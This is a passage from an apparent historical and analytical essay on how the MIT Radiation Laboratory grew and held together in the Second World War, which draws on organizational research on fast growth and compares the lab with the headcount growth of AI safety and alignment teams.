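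Germany's counter-offensive in the Ardennes that December supported his view. Snow and fog made it hard for pilots to tell the two sides apart, but controllers using SCR-584 radars kept fighter-bombers from attacking retreating Allied columns. People closer to the fighting could see how much help the forces still needed, while people at home had assumed the hard part was over.

In April 1945 Trump interviewed captured leaders of radar development at Telefunken, one of the main German manufacturers. They told him that a scientist or engineer could hardly ever go with a radar into a combat area to watch it perform or train its users. Trump concluded that this had set German radar back badly. It probably did, but he had just spent fourteen months running the American alternative, and the Germans had other handicaps. Baxter, for instance, blames Hitler's orders for the loss of two years of microwave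 research.

### Help for the Pacific

In Australia, the laboratory tried something similar to the Branch. *Australian Group Radiation Laboratory (AGRL)*, a historical note from the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory, describes a group that worked in Australia from July 1944 to April 1945. Compton and Edward Bowen had favoured sending people to Australia's own radar laboratory. According to Guerlac, they expected the Americans to learn nothing new about radar techniques there, but a lot about what American forces in the south-west Pacific needed. Marshall, the Branch's first director, later ran the Operational Research Section, a group of civilian scientists in Hawaii. Despite the section's name, most of its members were technical specialists like the Branch's staff rather than analysts of operations.

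These groups could not be everywhere. On Saipan, an island from which American bombers attacked Japan, a Microwave Early Warning set sat in its crates. It was presumably one of the five sets the laboratory built by hand, which were the entire wartime supply. Japanese aircraft raided the island's airfields in late 1944, and the radar was designed to give warning of such raids.

In England the Branch had supervised the installation of the same type of radar at Start Point, where it was in full operation by late March 1944, about two months after it arrived. A radar this heavy needs a good site, a construction crew and a commander willing to provide them. On a crowded island, someone who had never seen the radar work could easily have decided that fuel and bombs should come first. The Branch's engineers could have assembled the radar, but one of Bowles's advisers at headquarters might have helped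 just as much by persuading the commander to open the crates.

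## Rival explanations of why the laboratory held together

The Radiation Laboratory designed 48 percent of the radar equipment that the United States bought during the war, measured by cost, or about $1.35 billion out of $2.819 billion. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives a somewhat higher figure of $1.5 billion for the Radiation Laboratory's designs. In 1944, the peak year, the laboratory's share was $640 million out of $1.2 billion. It produced about 150 radar systems. NDRC's *Summary Technical Report of the National Defense Research Committee*, which DuBridge and Guerlac helped to write in 1946, counts about 100 types that the services had used or were about to use when the war ended. If both counts are right, about a third of the systems were neither used nor close to use by then.

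Members of the laboratory and later historians have given five main explanations of how several thousand people did this without breaking up into separate projects:

- The founders already knew and trusted one another.
- The organization forced component groups and systems groups to cooperate.
- Constant tests, in the laboratory and with users, exposed work that didn't fit.
- Plentiful money, high priority and a shared war kept everyone together.
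- The laboratory was only partly coherent, and its reputation hides the failures.

Several of these could be true at once. The most useful evidence is therefore whatever fits one of them and not the others.

### Founders who trusted one another

According to the NDRC report, the laboratory "scarcely" needed ways to coordinate its first members, because the group was small and extremely congenial. DuBridge, the laboratory's director, similarly called the physicists of the 1930s a fraternity. The historian Robert Buderi called DuBridge "the head of a scientific republic". The description fits because his staff had been his colleagues and friends before the war.

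The best evidence for this view is the first winter, when people who had never built a radar had one working in about two months. The personal network also kept bringing in useful people. Gerald Tape followed Robert Bacher from Cornell in 1942. According to the IEEE History Center, he worked on radar displays, relay radar and trainers, and wrote technical summaries for generals and admirals. In 1944 he joined the British Branch to work on combining radar with bombing systems. Someone who had moved around this much would have known whom to ask about most problems.

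The thirty founders were only about 2.5 percent of the research staff by 1945, so trust among them could have held the laboratory together only through the senior posts many of them occupied. According to the NDRC report, administration became an extremely heavy burden on the senior scientists in 1943, and younger people took over more of the responsibility. Three of the first ten division heads left for Los Alamos. If the laboratory had depended mainly on the founders' trust in one another, these changes should have done more damage than they did.

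The founders may have passed their habits on to the younger leaders before leaving. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because one could credit the founders with almost any good habit that lasted. The founders were also unusually able. Five of the first twenty staff members later won Nobel Prizes, and equally talented strangers might have done nearly as well.

### An organization that made groups cooperate

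Guerlac thought that the component and systems groups learned a great deal from having to depend on each other. The NDRC report goes further and calls their cooperation one of the major factors in the laboratory's success.

It also describes the role of project engineer, which made this cooperation much easier. The systems group named one for every new radar. He coordinated the design of the components, assembled the set and arranged its tests, then followed it into production and the field and worked on later modifications. The component specialists did not report to him, but everyone knew he was responsible for the whole radar. This addressed the main weakness of the component researchers' 1942 plan, which was that nobody would look after the complete set.

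The Steering Committee helped in a similar way. Its members ran the divisions, so they could carry out their own decisions, whereas a committee of advisers would have had to persuade others to act.

The laboratory's growth in 1942 is good evidence for this explanation. The workforce nearly quadrupled in the year DuBridge set up the divisions, and the laboratory kept producing radars. Project Cadillac, which drew on nine of the eleven divisions, is also hard to imagine without them. But the laboratory already worked well in 1941, before it had divisions, and the Loran group succeeded while hardly using them. The divisions probably mattered most for large projects that shared many parts with others.

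### Tests that settled arguments

Radar is fairly easy to test, because a set on a roof either picks up an aircraft or doesn't. A receiver that doesn't match the rest of the radar fails soon after somebody connects it. Two groups can therefore agree on what went wrong even when they have different priorities.

Field tests also helped the laboratory decide what to build. In 1941 the experimental radar on the destroyer *Semmes* guided the ship and three submarines into harbour through heavy fog, and picked out buoys that the lookouts couldn't see. The Navy ordered a production version. Another set, mounted in a truck, was collecting data at Deer Island in Boston Harbor when the United States entered the war. The officers guarding the harbour asked for it and used it day and night. The Army then ordered similar radars, the SCR-582s.

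The laboratory asked officers to describe their tactics and what had gone wrong with them, rather than hand it a specification for a radar set of a certain size and weight. The two sides then worked out the equipment and any new tactics together, sometimes over several weeks. The NDRC report credits many of the most spectacular achievements in radar to this approach.

The staff could get results from combat even faster than from trials. In early 1942 the laboratory used parts meant for interception radars to build submarine-hunting sets for the ten Army bombers at Boston's airport. The aircraft began finding and sinking submarines almost immediately, and the news made the staff work harder.

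The laboratory had much less feedback on bombing. Milton White, who headed the airborne division, called radar bombing "notably inaccurate and much worse than it needed to have been." He estimated that the bombs were only about 2 percent as concentrated as was theoretically possible. He blamed poor training and the lack of any method for scoring bombing in combat. Without scores, the designers couldn't easily tell whether a change to the radar had helped.

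Yet the groups working on bombing radar stayed coordinated. They kept producing working sets with compatible parts, even though crews could not bomb accurately with them. Tests inside the laboratory may well have kept the parts compatible. Contact with users seems to explain why much of the equipment was useful better than why the laboratory held together.

### Money, priority and a shared war

The historian Daniel Kevles emphasizes how few financial limits the physicists faced. Money probably prevented many quarrels, because two groups that disagreed about a design could often each build their own. The overlapping submarine-hunting projects of 1941 may be an example. But this means that money reduced the need for coherence rather than creating it.

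The war gave people a reason to put up with one another. According to the NDRC report, every staff member had immediate personal reasons to push the work ahead after Pearl Harbor. It's hard to argue about credit or office space when friends and relatives are at the front, though some people no doubt still did.

The laboratory's closure lends weak support to this view. After growing for five years, it closed within five months of Japan's surrender in 1945. The Research Laboratory of Electronics, which took over its basic research at MIT in 1946, began with twenty-six former members. If mutual trust or good organization had been enough to hold the laboratory together, more of the staff might have tried to stay. The support is weak because OSRD had ordered the laboratory to wind down and most of the academics had jobs to go back to.

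Money and the war poorly explain how the laboratory's cohesion changed over time. In the spring of 1944, the laboratory had plenty of money and the invasion of France was only weeks away, yet Karl Compton complained that the draft was ruining morale. In 1941, before the United States was at war, the staff were already working closely together, and some of them expected to finish the basic research within a year and go home. Money and the war also affected the whole laboratory, so they cannot explain why some of its projects went so much better than others.

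### The case that coherence was only partial

Owens (1994) takes a more sceptical view in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*. He argues that Vannevar Bush was disappointed by much of the partnership between science and government that OSRD created, especially its uncontrolled expansion and the failure of civilian oversight. Owens attributes this failure to the same approach that had let Bush mobilize scientists so quickly.

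Owens was writing about OSRD as a whole, so his argument doesn't show that the laboratory's own groups worked badly together. But the laboratory shared the conditions that make it easy to begin more projects than anyone can direct. It could start projects without waiting for a military request, the government reimbursed its costs, and its own director sat on the committee that supervised it. The best-documented case of a programme going wrong is airborne fire control, the use of radar to aim an aircraft's guns.

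### Airborne fire control

The laboratory began this work in 1941 and put considerable effort into it in 1942. Bombers needed better defenses against fighters, and gunners were poor at judging distance by eye.

A gunner has to aim ahead of a moving target, and how far ahead depends on its distance. Suppose a fighter crosses behind a bomber at 100 yards a second, 600 yards away. Bullets averaging 800 yards a second take 0.75 seconds to reach it, so the gunner has to aim 75 yards ahead. If the gunsight is set for 480 yards, it allows for only 0.6 seconds of flight, and the gunner aims 60 yards ahead. The bullets pass 15 yards behind the point the gunner wanted to hit, a distance greater than the wingspan of a typical fighter.

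Radar can measure a target's distance to within a few yards, but the gunsight has to turn this measurement into an aim, and the turret has to move the guns. The people designing the three had to agree on how accurate the measurements should be, how the radar would send them to the sight, and how to fit everything into a cramped turret. They had to do this for many combinations of aircraft and guns, and the NDRC report attributes much of the difficulty to this variety.

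The laboratory worked under NDRC Division 14, but Division 7 was responsible for gunsights and other fire control. The split lasted to the end, when Division 7 wrote its own volume on the subject, *Airborne Fire Control* (1946), and Division 14 also covered it in a volume on airborne radar.

The laboratory developed equipment ranging from simple range finders to radars that would follow a fighter automatically from a bomber's tail turret. Some B-29 bombers received a tail radar that the gunner had to steer by hand. But the Allies destroyed the German and Japanese air forces largely without such equipment. The exception was a range finder for the 75-millimetre cannon on the B-25 bomber, which crews used widely and successfully.

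Besides the split between NDRC divisions, the laboratory's own review blamed overambitious designs, overworked military testers, and changes in tactics that came before lightweight sets were ready. The laboratory had a motive to blame the split, which was mostly somebody else's doing, so its criticism of its own designs is more convincing. The B-25's range finder supports this criticism, because it was a simple device for one gun on one type of aircraft. Crews also fired the cannon mostly at ships and ground targets, which moved slowly enough that gunners hardly had to aim ahead, so the designers needed much less from the gunsight makers.

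Divided responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because the guns that defended England against the V-1 flying bomb in 1944 relied on equipment from three organizations. The Radiation Laboratory had designed the SCR-584 radar, Bell Laboratories had designed the computer, and Merle Tuve's group at Johns Hopkins University had developed the proximity fuze, a tiny radio device that set off a shell near its target. After the gunners moved to the coast in mid-July, they destroyed 1,286 flying bombs in six weeks. On the last day of the main attack, they shot down 68 of the 104 bombs detected.

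This equipment was easier to divide among groups than an aircraft turret, where nearly every change by one group affected the others. The radar sent a target's position to the computer, the computer aimed the guns, and the fuze worked without a connection to either. Because the equipment was on the ground, each group could also make its part heavier without making another group's part lighter.

Putting one organization in charge did not guarantee speed either. The laboratory designed both the radar and the computer for the Mark 56, a system for aiming naval guns. The trials succeeded and the Navy placed a large order, but the final prototypes weren't ready until after Japan surrendered.

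Comparing Project Cadillac with airborne fire control is more informative. The same laboratory ran both programmes during the same war, with much the same founders and money. Cadillac produced a working system in thirteen months, while airborne fire control produced little in several years. The founders' trust and the shared war therefore can't explain the difference. Cadillac had the Navy's firm support and a common Steering Committee, which suggests that priority and organization made the difference. It's hard to say which mattered more, because Cadillac had both.

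The failure also helps show where the laboratory's coherence ended. Its groups seem to have cooperated fairly well with one another, but less well with groups that answered to somebody else. In a similar case, the radar on Saipan sat in its crates while Japanese raids destroyed eleven B-29s and killed 45 Americans. The set went into full operation only on 3 January 1945, and the Air Forces' official historians blamed the delay on divided command.

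### Three other wartime laboratories

Other laboratories shared some of these causes and lacked others. Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, the jamming team that had left the Radiation Laboratory's buildings in 1942, grew to about 800 people under the electrical engineer Frederick Terman. One of its transmitters, Tuba, stood on the south coast of England and jammed the radar of German night fighters.

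Terman's laboratory somewhat strengthens the explanation that money and the war held the Radiation Laboratory together, because it had the same sponsor and the same enemy but a leader from a different field. It also slightly weakens the claim that a laboratory needed founders from the cyclotron groups. But it was an offshoot of the Radiation Laboratory, so it could have copied the larger laboratory's habits, and it was only about a fifth of the size. The secrecy around jamming also kept it from publishing a full record of its work, so it's difficult to know how well its groups cooperated.

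Los Alamos had a higher priority than the Radiation Laboratory and slightly more technical staff, about 1,400 compared with about 1,200. Its leaders included Bacher, Bainbridge and other physicists who had known one another for years. But it lacked regular contact with users. Its scientists tested parts of the bomb constantly but didn't test a complete one until July 1945, less than a month before the first attack.

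The example of Los Alamos weakens the idea that a large laboratory needs constant testing by users to stay coherent. It is consistent with both the founders' trust and the shared war as explanations, but we can't use it to tell them apart because Los Alamos had plenty of each. Its scientists also had the advantage of working towards one kind of weapon, while the Radiation Laboratory worked on 150 systems for different customers.

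Britain's TRE is the closest comparison, since it was nearly as large and developed a similar range of radars. The NDRC report says that the two laboratories thought and worked in nearly the same way, and understood each other quickly, because both had recruited mostly university physicists. This supports the view that a common background helped, though it is a weaker tie than personal friendship.

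TRE weakens the claim that DuBridge's particular organization was essential. Edward Bowen based his plan for three independent units on TRE's experience, so TRE presumably relied less on component groups that served everyone. But DuBridge remembered TRE as organized somewhat like his own laboratory, so this isn't certain. TRE better supports the explanation that testing held the laboratory together, because British scientists had very close relations with the armed services and their users were often only a short journey away.

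None of these four laboratories clearly failed, which limits what one can learn from them. A cause they all shared might also have been present in a laboratory that fell apart. To find out, one would need to compare them with a laboratory that had similar people and money but broke up into groups that couldn't work together.

### Why the evidence can't settle it

Most of what historians know about the laboratory's inner workings comes from people who belonged to it or worked for its sponsors. In an article published as the laboratory was closing, DuBridge called the radar programme one of the most extraordinary cooperative scientific efforts in history. Baxter was OSRD's official historian. Guerlac became the laboratory's historian only in 1943, so he had to reconstruct the first two years from documents and other people's memories.

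Guerlac also had some stake in how the public saw wartime science. According to Backhouse and Maas, he spent the first four months of 1945 working on the Bowman report, which contributed to Bush's advice to the president on science after the war. Even so, he wrote about the laboratory's problems and is the main source on the friction between its groups.

The participants' accounts disagree about basic facts. The NDRC report says the laboratory began with five component groups and set up its divisions in 1941, while Guerlac's book says it began with seven and set up the divisions in March 1942. The report also dates the first automatic tracking to March 1941 instead of 31 May. DuBridge and Guerlac signed the report within a year of the war's end, and it still contains these discrepancies. People's reasons for cooperating are much harder to remember correctly, so we should be careful about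 trusting anyone's memory of them.

The usual measure of the laboratory's success, the dollar value of its equipment, is also flawed because it reflects how much the services spent, which depends on the price of a radar as well as its usefulness. Spending totals don't capture events like the one on 20 March 1944, when trainees at the Start Point early-warning radar noticed a formation 170 miles out over the Atlantic. It was fourteen lost B-17s with 140 men aboard, preparing to ditch in the sea, and controllers guided them home. The services also wanted radar so badly that a less coherent laboratory might have sold them nearly as much.

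Better evidence may exist in the archives. NDRC Division 14 sent the Army and Navy regular reports on its projects, and the radar programme produced about 2,000 technical reports. A historian could use these, along with any surviving minutes of the Steering Committee, to measure how long each systems group waited for the components it had requested. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Pattern in the waiting times |
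|---|---|
| Founders' trust | Shortest between groups whose leaders were friends before the war, and longer after some of them left in 1943 |
| Organization | Similar for most projects inside the laboratory, and much longer where a part came from another NDRC division |
| Testing | Shorter after a joint test had shown which part was at fault |
| Money and priority | Shortest for the projects the Steering Committee ranked highest, whoever led them |
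| Partial coherence | Long or erratic for many projects, with frequent cancellations and duplicate designs |

The founders often led important projects, so a historian would have to compare projects of equal priority to separate the effect of friendship from the effect of priority. Cancelled projects would be especially useful to study, because participants had little reason to write about them later. An archive holds both a draft and an abbreviated edition of Guerlac's *History of radar in World War II* (1947), and comparing the two would show whether he cut any of the quarrels.

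## What research on organizations says about fast growth

The Radiation Laboratory is a single case, so even a perfect record of how its groups cooperated couldn't show whether other organizations can safely grow as fast. Most research on fast growth is about firms. Studies of software and research teams mainly look at how large a team is, not how quickly it grew.

### Penrose's limit

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can grow. They know its people and equipment well enough to plan an expansion. The firm can hire more managers, but the new ones have to learn from the existing ones, who then have less time to run the firm. *Firm growth and the job satisfaction of the startup workforce* (Bort, Wiklund and Yu, 2025) quotes her warning that if a firm expands faster than its members can gain experience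 with one another, "the efficiency of the firm will suffer."

Penrose's limit applies to how fast a firm grows, not to how large it can get. A firm can become very large if each set of new managers has time to gain experience before they have to train the next. Managers with foresight will therefore usually slow down after a period of fast growth. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* calls this prediction the "Penrose effect".

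The laboratory's history fits this prediction. Its workforce grew by 278 percent in 1942, and in 1943 administration became a heavy burden on its senior scientists. Growth fell to 59 percent that year, then to about 25 percent annually. But physicists were also scarce by then, and the laboratory was close to the 3,000 people DuBridge had planned for, so growth would probably have slowed anyway.

### Brooks's law

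Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers. When the project fell behind schedule he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he proposed Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take time to become useful, experienced programmers have to stop work to teach them, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification".

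An example shows why it matters that the project is late. Suppose ten people are working on a project and their manager adds five more. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced person's time. The team therefore does the work of seven and a half people for two months, and the work of fifteen after that. If the original ten had two months of work left, the project now takes two months and ten days. If they had a year left, it takes nine months. Adding the newcomers saves time only if the original ten had more than three months of work left.

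In early 1942 the laboratory's leaders expected the war to last for years, so most recruits had time to make up for the work lost in training them. Brooks's law would have applied better to urgent jobs, such as fitting radar to the ten Army bombers that arrived in Boston that February, where a physicist new to microwaves would mostly have slowed the others down.

### How many people need to talk

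A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who could talk to each other. Thirty people make 435 pairs, and the 1,189 scientists and engineers at the laboratory's peak made 706,266. The number of pairs grew more than 1,600-fold while the research staff grew fortyfold.

Most of these pairs never need to talk if an organization divides its work well. Suppose 1,200 people work in 60 groups of 20, and only the group leaders talk to other groups. Each group has 190 pairs, which makes 11,400, and the leaders add 1,770. The total of 13,170 is less than 2 percent of the 719,400 pairs that 1,200 people could form. If the organization also puts the groups into twelve divisions of five, and only division heads talk across divisions, then only 186 pairs of leaders need to talk instead of 1,770.

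For this to work, the groups have to agree on interfaces, meaning what each part does and how it connects to the others. A receiver's interface might specify the frequency it accepts, the size of the pipe that brings in the echo and the voltage it sends to the display. The receiver group can then redesign everything inside without consulting anyone. The laboratory's component groups could work partly in this way, but a change in one part often affected another, as in the earlier example of a receiver for a patrol aircraft.

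A badly placed boundary between teams can cut off people who need to talk. The computer scientist Melvin Conway argued in 1967 that organizations produce designs that copy their lines of communication, because the designers of two connecting parts have to talk to make them fit. The split between the designers of the laboratory's airborne gun-aiming radars and the designers of the gunsights was one such boundary.

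### The share of newcomers

If an organization grows by a factor of *g* in a year and nobody leaves, newcomers make up 1 − 1/*g* of it at the end of the year. One that doubles is half newcomers, and one that triples is two-thirds newcomers. Departures raise the share, because newcomers also replace the people who left.

| Growth over a year | Newcomers' share | Newcomers per existing member |
|---|---|---|
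| Laboratory in 1943 (1,700 to 2,700) | 37% | 0.6 |
| Doubling | 50% | 1 |
| Tripling | 67% | 2 |
| Laboratory in 1942 (450 to 1,700) | 74% | 2.8 |
| Laboratory in 1941 (about 30 to 450) | 93% | 14 |

At the 1942 ratio of newcomers to existing members, if each newcomer had taken up a tenth of one existing member's time, teaching would have taken 28 percent of the existing members' time. That would have been a serious loss when the laboratory was also starting to put its radars into production.

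The real burden was probably lighter. People arrived throughout the year, so someone hired in January could help teach those who came in July. Many newcomers were technicians and clerks, who needed less teaching than a receiver designer. The existing members also had less of a head start than managers in an old firm, since nobody had worked at the laboratory for more than fourteen months when the year began.

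By this measure 1941 was much harder than 1942, yet the laboratory came through it well, probably because it was still small.

### What makes growth easier to absorb

Brooks's law is about adding people to an existing project, but an organization can also give new people new projects. The laboratory often did this in 1942, when it more than doubled its number of radar systems, though each project also grew. A new group working on a harbour radar didn't have to slow down the people designing an aircraft radar, except when both groups needed the same component specialists.

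Shared training helps too, because people who already know one another and much of the work need less of experienced managers' time, which Penrose saw as a limit on growth. The laboratory's first physicists had this advantage, but it shrank as the laboratory hired more widely.

The third aid to growth is slack, meaning uncommitted money, equipment or staff time. Penrose thought slack encourages growth because managers want to put idle resources to use. *Swinging a double edged sword* (2010), a study of six years of data on firms, found that slack directly increased growth but also made firms' management less entrepreneurial, which slowed growth. The laboratory had plenty of slack in its budget but little in its buildings or its senior scientists' time. By Penrose's argument, the scientists' time mattered most, so generous funding alone can't explain how the laboratory absorbed so many people.

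### What happens to firms that grow fast

The largest recent test of Penrose's limit supports it. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) followed 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019 and compared each firm with itself over time. When a firm's own hiring made it grow 10 percentage points faster in one year, it grew about 4.4 points more slowly the next. The study repeated earlier work on 11,525 Swedish firms, which had also found that faster growth made firms grow more slowly later.

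Part of the Dutch result may come from the method. The data cover only about four years per firm, and one year of fast growth raises a firm's average, which makes its other years look slow. A firm may also slow down because it has run out of customers rather than because its managers are overloaded. The average firm had only about 13 employees, closer in size to the laboratory's first meeting than to the laboratory of 1942.

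Some firms grow by buying other companies, which brings in people who already know how to work together. In their Swedish study, Lockett and colleagues found that acquisitions sped up later hiring. In the Dutch data, acquisitions slightly slowed hiring the next year and sped it up only after two to four years. An organization that recruits a ready-made group may therefore still need time to absorb it, though the physicists Isidor Rabi brought from Columbia seem to have settled in much faster.

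Bort and colleagues studied firms closer to the laboratory in size and speed. They matched 7,962 employee reviews on Glassdoor to 263 American start-ups. The typical reviewer's firm had about 400 employees. Job satisfaction rose with the previous year's headcount growth until that growth reached about 138 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 100 to 175 percent), then fell. If nobody left, newcomers would make up about 58 percent of a firm that had grown by 138 percent.

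The laboratory's growth in 1942 was twice that rate. In the start-ups, going from 135 to 275 percent growth lowered satisfaction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is a small effect for such extreme growth, and Bort and colleagues concluded that Penrose's limit may matter less today than she expected. But satisfaction doesn't measure the quality of people's work, and employees who write reviews may differ from their colleagues. The laboratory's administrators did worry about morale in 1942, but because of unequal pay.

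Other evidence on employees is less encouraging. *Growing Pains in Scale-Ups* (Genedy, Hellerstedt and colleagues, 2024) found that scaling was associated with more burnout and lower job satisfaction among 10,908 employees of new Swedish firms.

Growing too early can also endanger the firm. *When do startups scale?* (Lee and Kim, 2024) counts a start-up as scaling from its first job advertisement for a manager or salesperson. The study used 6.3 million advertisements from more than 38,000 American start-ups, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup?* (2024). Start-ups that scaled within six to twelve months of founding were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail, Knowledge at Wharton reports, and no more likely to end in a successful sale or stock market listing.

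Start-ups that scaled early ran fewer experiments, so they may have built a workforce around a product that few people wanted. The laboratory also grew early, but it had a radar working on a roof while it still had only a few dozen people. The government also paid its costs, so a mistake that would have bankrupted a start-up might only have ended one of the laboratory's projects.

### Large teams in software and research

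Most studies of software teams find that each person produces less as the team grows. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated a large study of GitHub projects using four different analysis tools, and found the same negative relationship between team size and output per person with each. But *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study in which the output of open-source projects grew faster than the number of people, though this advantage began to fade above ten members.

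Lower output per person is a much weaker finding than Brooks's law. If ten people produce 10 units each and fifteen produce 8 each, the larger team is less efficient but produces 120 units instead of 100. The laboratory's sponsors could reasonably accept that trade in wartime.

For research, the best-known finding concerns the kind of work that teams of different sizes produce. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its references, and developmental if later papers cite them together. Their index is

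D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. As teams grew from one author to fifty, the disruption of their papers fell by 70 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared scientists with themselves in teams of different sizes.

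*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) argues that the apparent decline in disruption with team size is mostly a measurement error. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer list makes it more likely that a later paper will cite at least one of them, which lowers the disruption index. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers to make the lists equally long, the pattern reversed. They also scored 47 million papers against one reference at a time and averaged the results. Disruption then rose with team size, from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

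Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* with data on 9.4 million articles. Among papers with the same number of references, those with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be in the most developmental 5 percent. Lin and colleagues also objected that the new measure gives obscure references as much weight as important ones. For example, a Nobel-winning 1995 paper extended another group's discovery of a new state of matter from rubidium to sodium. It scores −0.55 on the original index but +0.61 on the new one.

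The reply is more convincing about how large teams work. Deleting references by itself raises a paper's disruption score, and Huang and Xie deleted the most from the largest teams. But Wu was defending his own earlier finding, and the reply doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive work when reference lists are the same length.

The laboratory's history fits the original finding well. Two physicists in Birmingham built the cavity magnetron, and a much larger organization developed it into about 150 radar systems. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), an earlier defence of the finding, reported that small teams' most transformative work can take a decade or more to have an effect. The laboratory had five years, so developing an existing breakthrough was the sensible choice.

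None of these studies measured how fast a research laboratory grew. They also counted a paper's authors rather than an institution's employees, so the laboratory could count as one very large team or as dozens of small ones. Jim Lawson's switch and Luis Alvarez's landing system each began with one person's idea and depended on other groups to become part of a working radar.

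## How alignment teams have grown

Alignment teams have grown much more slowly than the Radiation Laboratory did, and most of them are still smaller than the laboratory was in its first winter. A more exact comparison is difficult because most published figures cover AI safety, a wider field that also includes testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and preventing their misuse.

### Counting the field

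The most detailed public estimate, from September 2025, lists 68 active organizations doing technical AI safety research, with the equivalent of about 620 full-time workers. In 2022, its compiler put that number at about 300. About 500 more people did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work in 2025, up from about 100.

At its peak the laboratory had nearly twice as many scientists and engineers as this whole field had in 2025. They all worked for one organization, while the average AI safety organization had nine people. The larger teams in the estimate include 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and 31 at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Among AI companies, the estimate lists 40 people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 30 at Google DeepMind, and 15 at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

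These numbers are rough. The compiler estimated company teams partly from their published research, which could easily miss people who publish little. A member of one university group said the group had about 18 technical researchers, not 10. The list also leaves out many Chinese institutes and academics who don't call their work AI safety, but it includes the staff of training programmes and counts one organization, Apart Research, twice.

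Counts of safety staff at AI companies depend heavily on which jobs are included. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes her column, she counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, thirteen times as many as in the other estimate. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many safety researchers in the six months between the estimates, so Olson probably used a much broader definition. None of the four companies seems to publish its own count of alignment researchers.

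### Doubling times

As for the laboratory, the average doubling time for these groups is the number of months divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the final size to the starting size.

| Group | Who counts | Change | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | Scientists and engineers | About 30 to 1,189, 1940–45 | 10 to 11 |
| Technical AI safety | Full-time equivalents at listed organizations | About 300 to 600, 2022–25 | 36 |
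| Technical AI safety | The same, long-run trend | 21% a year, 2010–25 | 44 |
| AISI | All technical staff | Over 30 to over 100, by mid-2026 | About 21 or fewer |
| Anthropic | All employees | 85 to 300, during 2023 | About 6 |
| OpenAI | All employees | 375 to 770, during 2023 | About 9 |

The long-run trend probably understates how fast the field has grown. The estimate behind it seems to use the same staff count for each organization in every year since its founding, so Anthropic would have had 40 safety researchers in 2021, when the company had just started. This makes the early field look too large and hides any growth inside organizations.

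The three-year figure is better, but it would still be wrong if the two estimates missed different shares of the field. If the 2025 estimate missed half of the people and the 2022 estimate missed nobody, the field would have doubled about every 18 months, still much more slowly than the laboratory's research staff did.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown from over 30 technical staff to over 100, but how quickly is uncertain because the older page on its website that gives the first figure has no date. The UK government created the institute in 2023, so the growth took three years at most. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, which doesn't quite fit with the institute's own figure of more than 100 technical staff alone. Many of these people test models for dangerous uses such as cyberattacks,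 and there is no public figure for the size of the institute's alignment team.

That team also supports researchers elsewhere. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants and said its total funding had reached £27 million. Recipients can get up to £1 million, computing power and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. OSRD similarly paid for microwave research outside the Radiation Laboratory. The government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so the institute may soon grow further.

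AI companies as a whole have at times grown as fast as the laboratory. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives the 2023 figures in the table, which cover all staff, including salespeople and managers. An alignment team at Anthropic or OpenAI that year therefore worked in a company where about half the staff or more had arrived within the previous twelve months, even if the team had hired nobody.

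### Fellowships and the shortage of mentors

Many newcomers to alignment research start in a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which an experienced researcher mentors them on a project. According to an April 2026 survey of the field, these programmes were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 technical fellows that year. Many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and some still leave places empty.

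MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10 percent founded an organization. Other programmes probably have lower rates. If 80 percent of 2,000 fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year, but it gained only about 100 a year between 2022 and 2025. Some fellows attend more than one programme, and the headcounts miss some people, but neither seems likely to explain the gap. Many fellows must either leave the field or fail to find a permanent job in it.

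One reason is a shortage of people to supervise them. Interviews with hiring managers suggest that organizations have too few senior researchers, so they look for recruits who can already work without much help. Research managers are especially hard to find. This shortage resembles Penrose's limit on growth. The laboratory's recruiters in 1940 had an easier task, because most of the physicists they hired had already run their own experiments.

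Other people move into alignment from machine-learning engineering, the work of building and training AI models. There is no public count of them, but conference papers suggest the number is substantial. Large machine-learning conferences accepted 48 papers on safety in 2022 and 370 in 2024, according to an analysis that used an AI model to classify them. The number of papers doubled about every eight months, much faster than headcount grew. Some of the increase may come from researchers writing more papers each, or more often describing ordinary work as safety research. But many of the authors probably work on other subjects too, and would not appear in a count of people at AI safety organizations.

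### Moving people inside a company

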